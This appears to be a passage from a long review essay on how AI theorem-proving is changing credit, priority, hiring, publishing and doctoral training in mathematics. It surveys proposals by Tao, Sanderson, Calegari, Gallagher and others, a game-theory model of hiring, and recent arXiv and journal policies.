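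Juhász's dilemma leaves out problems that are valuable mainly for what they teach the person who solves them. Hardly anyone needs to know how large the numbers in Mel Nathanson's sets must be, but a student could have learned a great deal by finding out. A cancer drug helps patients who don't know how it works, whereas the public gets much less from an abstract theorem that nobody understands. This doesn't justify withholding a cure, or a theorem that would lead to one, from anybody. But solving every beginner's problem in an afternoon takes away students' chances to learn, and Juhász has reason to care about that loss because he wants to preserve people's ability to understand.

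His best reply to Tao is that solved problems usually lead to deeper ones. That happened with the Riemann hypothesis, when people immediately asked how far the method would go. But the company Axiom answered part of that question within ten days. Good new problems keep appearing, but machines can solve those too. Whether people will run short of problems depends on whether new ones appear faster than machines solve them, and nobody has measured either rate.

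The Cambridge mathematician Matthew Colbrook has responded to the same situation by sharing more. In *AIM*, Colbrook (2026) introduces a public list of open problems in applied mathematics, with precise statements, motivation and references, where anyone can post a proposed solution. He hopes that students and early-career researchers in particular will use it to learn and to ask better questions. If an AI system solves one of the problems overnight, students can still study it, but they will need a reason other than being the first to solve it.

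### Priority and human authorship

Some mathematicians want to be first. *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman cares less about beauty than about solving a difficult problem before anyone else. Competing to be first has driven people like him to years of effort, so the custom has some value, even if it looks a little childish from outside.

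Priority also has drawbacks. Bessis believes his best theorem is one he announced on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote up. He had hoped a younger mathematician would write it up, then realized that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive. An AI company that announces hundreds of results at once may remove that incentive on a much larger scale. The race to be first is also why a rumor is dangerous. If mathematicians cared less about being first, they would have less reason to keep quiet, although a company seeking publicity would still have a reason to race.

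The Leiden Declaration says that credit and responsibility should stay with human beings, not automated systems. Part of the reason is practical, since someone has to answer for a paper's errors and missing citations. The declaration also says that AI may obscure the collective human labor behind a result but doesn't replace it.

The person responsible for a proof may no longer deserve credit for it, since someone can take responsibility for a machine's proof without having had any of its ideas. If all the credit must go to a human, it would probably go to whoever typed the prompt, who may have done very little. For much the same reason, Gowers, who signed neither text, was unsure that every theorem needs a human author. The declaration's remark about collective labor suggests a better answer, which is to credit the people who developed the ideas in the proof. When Roman Sauer recognized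 his favorite trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, he and the others who had developed it had a stronger claim to credit than anyone who had merely run the model. The declaration asks authors to make an active effort to find such sources, and to say so in print when they can't.

### Is understanding the only aim?

Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist who signed the September letter, welcomed the Leiden Declaration and said that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, calls human understanding the primary goal. In a statement published by the University of Edinburgh, Scholze compares mathematical ideas to children, who need years of care. He doesn't want AI to educate his children, and he thinks about his mathematics without it.

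The declaration that both men support is broader, and says there are many reasons to do mathematics, from curiosity to the wish to solve practical problems. Juhász puts public knowledge first and thinks a solution can benefit people whatever the researchers got out of finding it. Timothy Nguyen goes further and calls understanding in some sense a luxury. Tsimerman wants to win. It's hard to see how anyone could prove that one of these aims is the true one, and mathematics has benefited from people who pursued each of them.

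These motives matter for what happens next, however, because AI serves some of them better than others. It is already excellent for people who need to know whether a theorem is true, but bad for those who want to prove a result first. It gives those who want to understand mathematics far more to study, but perhaps less reason to spend years learning enough to study it.

### Who should decide?

In December, Braverman argued that mathematicians should ask what they want to happen to mathematics instead of what will happen to it. As long as theorems were hard to prove, mathematicians could rely on familiar measures of success to settle questions of value. Now they have to decide openly which questions are worth pursuing. He would let those who care most about understanding, competition, joy, education or applications make their case, and have the community decide how to combine these aims.

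Outsiders may accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts, but Braverman answers that revising their standards is part of the job. If someone invented alchemy, nobody would blame appraisers for cutting the price of gold the same day. In his view, AI can help people explore their options, but it can't decide what matters to them.

He is surely right that people have to judge how important a theorem is. But mathematicians aren't the only ones whose judgment matters, because the value placed on mathematics also depends on what students, universities and governments want from it. Mathematicians can decide whom to admire and which talks to attend, and they have a good deal of say over whom to hire, but they can't decide how much public money they get or which problems a company gives its models. The medalists acknowledge that the people who control the technology will largely determine whether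 it helps or harms the field.

The Leiden Declaration asks governments to pay for public computing and regulate the industry so that mathematicians have some independence. Braverman argues that a community can credibly judge what matters only if plenty of people are actively doing mathematics. A small group defending the importance of work that nobody else does would convince few people.

### What all sides would keep

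All of these writers want there still to be people who can understand mathematics. Even Nguyen expects that interpreting what machines produce will take a whole community of mathematicians. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences said in an October report on AI that human expertise will remain essential for choosing questions, providing key ideas, judging whether results are reliable, developing understanding and putting discoveries to use (quoted in Tao 2026, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*). It already looks doubtful that only humans can provide key ideas, since a Claude model found the core algorithm for 3-SAT without human input. Both Juhász and Harris would accept the rest of the list.

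Mathematicians also widely support crediting earlier authors. The declaration and the letter both demand it, and Juhász, who has no objection to machines competing with people, insists that competition doesn't excuse poor attribution or the misuse of ideas shared in confidence. None of the mathematicians cited here wants mathematics to become private property. Harris calls it a gift and Juhász calls it public knowledge, but both want students to be able to read a proof without a company's permission.

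## How could credit, hiring, publishing and training change?

Mathematicians can't do much about how trillion-dollar companies behave, but as Calegari points out, they have far more control over whom they hire, what they publish and how they train students. They mostly reward people for being first to prove a theorem, which AI now often does faster.

Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, describes the result from a doctoral student's point of view. The present rules, he writes, reward using AI to solve as many important problems as possible, as quickly as possible, and writing up the solutions only just well enough to publish. Once some people do this, everyone else has to do the same or lose jobs to them. Harlev had used AI to solve an open problem about queues, then spent three weeks with his adviser rewriting the proof until they found an idea that made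 it flow naturally. The rewriting gave him a better understanding of the proof, but partway through he began to worry that somebody would publish first and he would lose credit for it.

Other young mathematicians are worried too. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports a survey by MIT doctoral students in which 76.3% of respondents expected getting an academic post to become harder. One person quoted in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) asks how hiring committees will "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers".

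Several mathematicians have suggested other things to reward. Four questions help to test their suggestions:

- Can AI cheaply produce the thing rewarded?
- Can committees judge it consistently?
- Does it favor people with the best models or the right contacts?
- Does it give a student a reason to spend years learning?

### Credit for digesting proofs

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for finding a proof, especially for finding it first, and more for the work that follows. In his July lecture, he started from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and repeatedly found it incomplete. Solutions can be wrong, so somebody has to verify them. A correct proof can be unreadable, so somebody has to explain it. Even a readable proof does little for its field until other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, the most important results have to reach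 textbooks in their natural form, with the right proof in place of the first one, a stage Tao calls canonicalization.

The prime number theorem, which says that the number of primes up to x is close to x divided by its natural logarithm, has been through all these stages. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it in 1896. In 1980 Donald Newman found a much shorter argument, and in 1997 Don Zagier presented it in four pages. Histories of the subject usually begin with Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin, but a student today may well learn the theorem from the work of Newman and Zagier.

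Canonicalization also helps people outside mathematics. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao says that engineers and physicists won't dig through the latest research papers for something useful. He considers canonicalization the most valuable stage and the hardest for AI to speed up, because a whole community has to agree on the result.

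It can take decades, which is a drawback for a young mathematician. A hiring committee would have to look for earlier signs of the same work, such as a simplified proof, a lecture course or a set of notes that other people use. Refereeing is harder to reward because reports are usually confidential.

Tao also suggests that a result shouldn't be published, even if Lean has verified the proof, unless its authors can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. By this standard, Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not ready for a journal in November, since he admitted that he hadn't mastered one of its main subjects. People could still download the code and rely on the theorem, but nobody would get credit until they had earned it by understanding the proof.

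### Credit for motivated explanations

Gowers would give most of the credit for a machine's proof to the person who explains it, and Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, has tried to define the kind of explanation that deserves it. A "motivated explanation" answers "how would you think of that?" Unlike a proof, which puts definitions first and must be correct throughout, it introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, and it may start from an idea that is simple and wrong.

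For example, suppose you want to send four bits, each a 0 or a 1, over a line that may flip one of them. A textbook might begin by defining a table of zeros and ones with three rows and seven columns, then prove that it gives a code that corrects one error. The reader can check the proof without knowing where the table came from.

A motivated explanation could start with the obvious plan of sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote. This works, but it takes 12 bits to send four. A shorter plan is to add one bit that makes the number of 1s even. If a bit flips, the number becomes odd, so the receiver knows there is an error but not where it is. Several checks on different groups of bits might locate it. Three checks have eight possible outcomes, which is just enough for one to mean no error and the other seven to each mark an error in a different position. Seven positions have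 room for the four message bits and three check bits.

We still have to choose the groups. Every position from 1 to 7 is a sum of some of the numbers 4, 2 and 1, so one check can cover the positions that use a 4, another those that use a 2, and a third those that use a 1. If the 4 check and the 2 check fail but the 1 check passes, the error is in position 6. Richard Hamming published this code in 1950. The table that seemed mysterious just records which positions each check covers.

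Sanderson admits that no software will ever check such explanations the way Lean checks proofs. But a judge can ask of each new idea whether it is clear where it came from, and Sanderson thinks this is close enough to a yes-or-no question to be practical. The answer still depends on the reader, because a step that seems natural to a number theorist may seem to a student to come from nowhere. LLMs currently explain research badly, so for now rewarding good explanations favors people. If LLMs learn to explain research well, readers will learn as little about an author from a written explanation as they do from a written proof.

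Sanderson's best example of such work is Part IV of *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, where experts introduce more than two dozen fields. Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing the book. He has said he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without a Fields Medal. Sanderson thinks it is a shame that a mathematician should need the highest prize for proving theorems to feel free to spend time explaining them.

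### Reworking machine results, and slowing down

Calegari wants departments to hire people who go back over what machines have proved, look for paths the machines missed and find new questions. His example is the second-generation proof of the classification of finite simple groups. That project has taken about 40 years, so a student would need something smaller.

*No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a public repository called oai-math-revised, where mathematicians annotate and revise the papers that OpenAI released in October, adding missing citations and clarifying proofs. A committee could read the repository's record of who changed what. But the record doesn't show whether a contributor worked out a correction or got it from an AI system, so the committee would still have to talk to the contributor.

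Calegari has been distressed by how many mathematicians, at every level, can't explain to someone even slightly outside their field why their work is interesting. A committee could easily ask every candidate to give such an explanation.

Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, would also slow the pace of research. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026) compares AI to doping in sport, as something people now feel they need just to keep up. She also blames mathematicians for giving more and larger prizes to a few people and for admiring those with the most papers in prestigious journals. In her "slow maths", mathematicians would stop racing to publish and would value the idea behind a result, rewriting its proof and sharing methods as much as the technique that completes it.

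This is an attractive way to work, but Gallagher doesn't explain how anyone would enforce it. If most mathematicians slow down and hiring stays the same, the few who don't slow down will get the jobs. A reader of Gallagher's essay objected that comparing mathematics to a sport makes it sound like a hobby, and that governments may stop paying for it if it seems to make less progress. The reader thought Europeans might persuade their governments to fund mathematics without AI as part of human culture, but Americans would not. The reader did agree with valuing ideas and shared methods.

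### The end of ownership culture

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch at MIT propose the most thorough change. They expect mathematicians to abandon "ownership culture", the custom of giving lasting credit for a theorem to whoever proved it first, and to value people instead for deep understanding, judgment, vision, communication and care for a shared culture. Papers would still count in hiring but would no longer be decisive. Committees would rely more on talks, discussions, mentoring and collaboration, and students would take more oral examinations.

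They also outline AI-assisted research labs, where people think about a problem together, use AI carefully and check its output. A student there would learn by arguing with colleagues, who could later describe what the student had contributed.

An applicant can't easily consult an LLM while answering questions at a blackboard, so this kind of evidence is hard to fake. It also lets people who choose not to use AI compete on more equal terms. But applicants can provide it only if someone invites them. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Experts could judge his paper without knowing anything about him. Under a system that depended mainly on talks and personal connections, they might never have noticed him.

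In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes a scheme that would still judge papers but give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a mathematician did it by hand. Credit might still go to the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organization of a theory.

Standard tools keep improving, so a student could spend a year on an argument that no existing model can find, then lose the credit when a new model comes out the week before an interview. Someone with early access to an unreleased model could also pass off its work as their own, since standard tools wouldn't reproduce it.

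| What mathematicians would reward | Can AI produce it cheaply? | Can committees judge it consistently? | Whom might it favor? | Does it give students a reason to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digestion and canonicalization (Tao) | Drafts, but not acceptance by other people | Yes, but often years later | People whose work colleagues already read | Yes, if committees reward the early stages |
| Motivated explanations (Sanderson) | Not well so far | Partly, by asking where each idea comes from | Good writers | Yes, while people explain better than AI |
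| Reworking machine results (Calegari) | Shorter proofs, yes; good new questions, less clearly | Fairly well, since the results are public | People with the best models | Yes, because they need to know the field |
| Slow mathematics (Gallagher) | The rewriting, increasingly | There is no clear test yet | People with permanent jobs | Yes, if somebody pays them |
| Understanding shown in person (Etingof and Gerovitch) | No | Only if interviewers use similar questions and standards | Confident speakers with good contacts | Yes, directly |
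| What AI can't reproduce (Guo) | No, by definition | Only if everyone tests against the same models | People with unreleased models | Weakly, because the boundary keeps moving |

The evidence that is hardest to fake with AI is therefore also the most likely to be judged unfairly. People who don't know the author can compare written work, but it shows less and less about what the author understands. Committees will probably have to use both kinds of evidence.

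### Two candidates

Suppose Mira and Tom are equally able doctoral students. Mira learns her field thoroughly and finishes with few papers. Tom uses AI to solve problems and finishes with many papers that he can't explain. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models choices like theirs. In one of its examples, with the numbers scaled up here, a job is worth 100 points, the extra effort of deep study subtracts 40 points for a student like Mira, and interviewers identify nine out of ten applicants who don't understand their field. Committees consider each applicant separately.

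| Committee's rule | Mira's result | Tom's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Hire anyone with many papers | −40 | 100 |
| Require many papers and a good interview | −40 | 10 |
| Require only a good interview | 60 | 10 |

If the committee adds an interview but still insists on a long list of papers, Mira passes the interview but fails the papers requirement, so her extra work gets her nothing. That rule suits only students who can both learn a field deeply and write many papers. Under the last rule, Mira's choice is worthwhile as long as the interview catches at least 40% of people like Tom, which doesn't seem a very high standard.

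In the model, however, people who understand their field always pass the interview, while in practice they may fail because they are nervous, are working in a second language, or think well but slowly. If half of those who understood failed, Mira's average result would drop to 10, the same as Tom's. Committees can reduce such mistakes by giving candidates more than one conversation and time to prepare.

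Limiting how many papers applicants can submit would also help Mira. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on asked applicants for three papers, and that the main German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a small selection. Tom would then gain little from his other twenty papers. But AI could have written his best three, so the committee would still need to question him about them.

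Pal and Park also find that hiring committees' expectations can be self-fulfilling, however highly departments value understanding. If committees expect every applicant to have studied like Tom, they will treat a good interview as luck and reject even Mira. Students who see this have no reason to study like her. Pal and Park conclude that departments have to commit together, in advance, to hiring people who demonstrate understanding. They also advise departments to announce that a huge number of papers won't be enough to get a job, before anyone applies with one.

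Harlev, by contrast, wants departments to state in this season's job listings which activities they value, without waiting for each other. He expects agreement to emerge as others follow. His advice makes sense for now, because most people finishing a doctorate this year learned their field before AI could do the research for them. A good interview is therefore still strong evidence of understanding, and a department that acts alone can hire well, though that may no longer be true in five years.

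The model's most doubtful assumption is that people who use AI learn nothing from it. Isaac Rajagopal understood ChatGPT's proof about sums very well, partly because he had already struggled with the problem. A committee that rejected everyone who had used AI would reject people like him.

### Training students

Doctoral students have traditionally proved new theorems and written them up as a thesis. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes organizing the doctorate around the student's development instead, including technical competence, judgment, understanding and responsible participation in mathematical culture. Tao would restrict AI quite tightly in teaching, because producing correct homework isn't the goal of training a mathematician.

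Harvard CMSA's *CMSA Summit on PhD math education in the age of AI* (2026) lists a closed meeting about the mathematics doctorate, held at Harvard on 17 and 18 September. According to Pal and Park, its participants similarly recommended putting less weight on the text of a thesis and more on the defense and other in-person assessments. An examiner might change one assumption in a theorem and ask the student which steps of the proof still hold. A student who had only submitted an AI's proof would find this difficult.

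Many universities already hold a thesis defense, but students rarely fail it. Pal and Park's argument about interviews also applies here. Students will prepare for a test of understanding only if failing it has consequences. Universities would have to be willing to delay a degree, and they would need to warn students years in advance.

Students can change how they learn without waiting for new rules. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) advises them to regularly explain the mathematics they are learning to others, and to set aside time to work independently even when AI is available. Both habits help prepare them for oral examinations.

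### What institutions have done so far

By early December 2026, institutions had done more to prohibit the misuse of AI than to reward understanding. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. The paper disproving Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is an awkward case because, as Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes, it names only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this, saying the whole company had contributed and he didn't want to single out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof.

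arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before journals review them, suspends authors for a year if there is clear evidence that they submitted unchecked LLM output. Such evidence includes invented references or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. The rule also catches only careless authors, since Tom could check his references and still not understand his proofs.

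Since October, arXiv has also limited each author to two new submissions a month. The number of new combinatorics papers had almost doubled since 2025, according to Harlev, who fears that journals won't be able to review so many. The limit stops anyone from posting hundreds of papers, but 24 a year is still far more than most mathematicians write. Harlev points to stricter changes in machine learning, where the conference ICLR and the journal TMLR have introduced submission quotas. TMLR now also gives more weight to clear writing when deciding which papers to accept.

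Many journals and professional organizations have guidelines on disclosing AI use, as the Leiden Declaration recommends, but the details vary. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants every journal and conference to require a detailed account. He begins with his own, reporting that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, check facts, remind him of words and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. A committee can use such a disclosure to decide what to ask about. But disclosure depends on honesty, and people will be less honest if they expect to lose credit for admitting they used AI.

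Mathematicians have also created new places to publish. Tao lists *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks, and the Palomar registry for formal proofs. The video journal comes closest to putting his proposals into practice, because its reviewers judge how well a person explains a result. But a speaker could still read out an AI-written script, and viewers can't interrupt with questions as a live audience can.

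On 15 October the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million program to help mathematicians adapt to AI, including workshops on standards for evaluating it. Torres points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are funding part of the program and also supplying the tools those standards are meant to govern. Mathematicians therefore have a good reason to insist on writing the standards independently, even though the companies' involvement doesn't make the standards wrong.

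Other changes are still under discussion. Theoretical computer scientists are deciding what to do about FOCS, one of their two leading conferences. An accepted paper there helps people get jobs, much as a journal article does in mathematics. On 4 December, in his introduction to Braverman's essay, Scott Aaronson asked readers to fill in a survey about how the conference should change now that AI can prove theorems better than people. The organizers haven't announced results yet.

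In September, a working group in the same field had proposed that hiring committees consider at most three works per applicant and hold "chalk talks", in which applicants explain technical details at a blackboard. Like those from the Harvard meeting, these are recommendations that each department can adopt or reject, so people applying for jobs this winter may find that some committees count papers while others ask them to explain just three.
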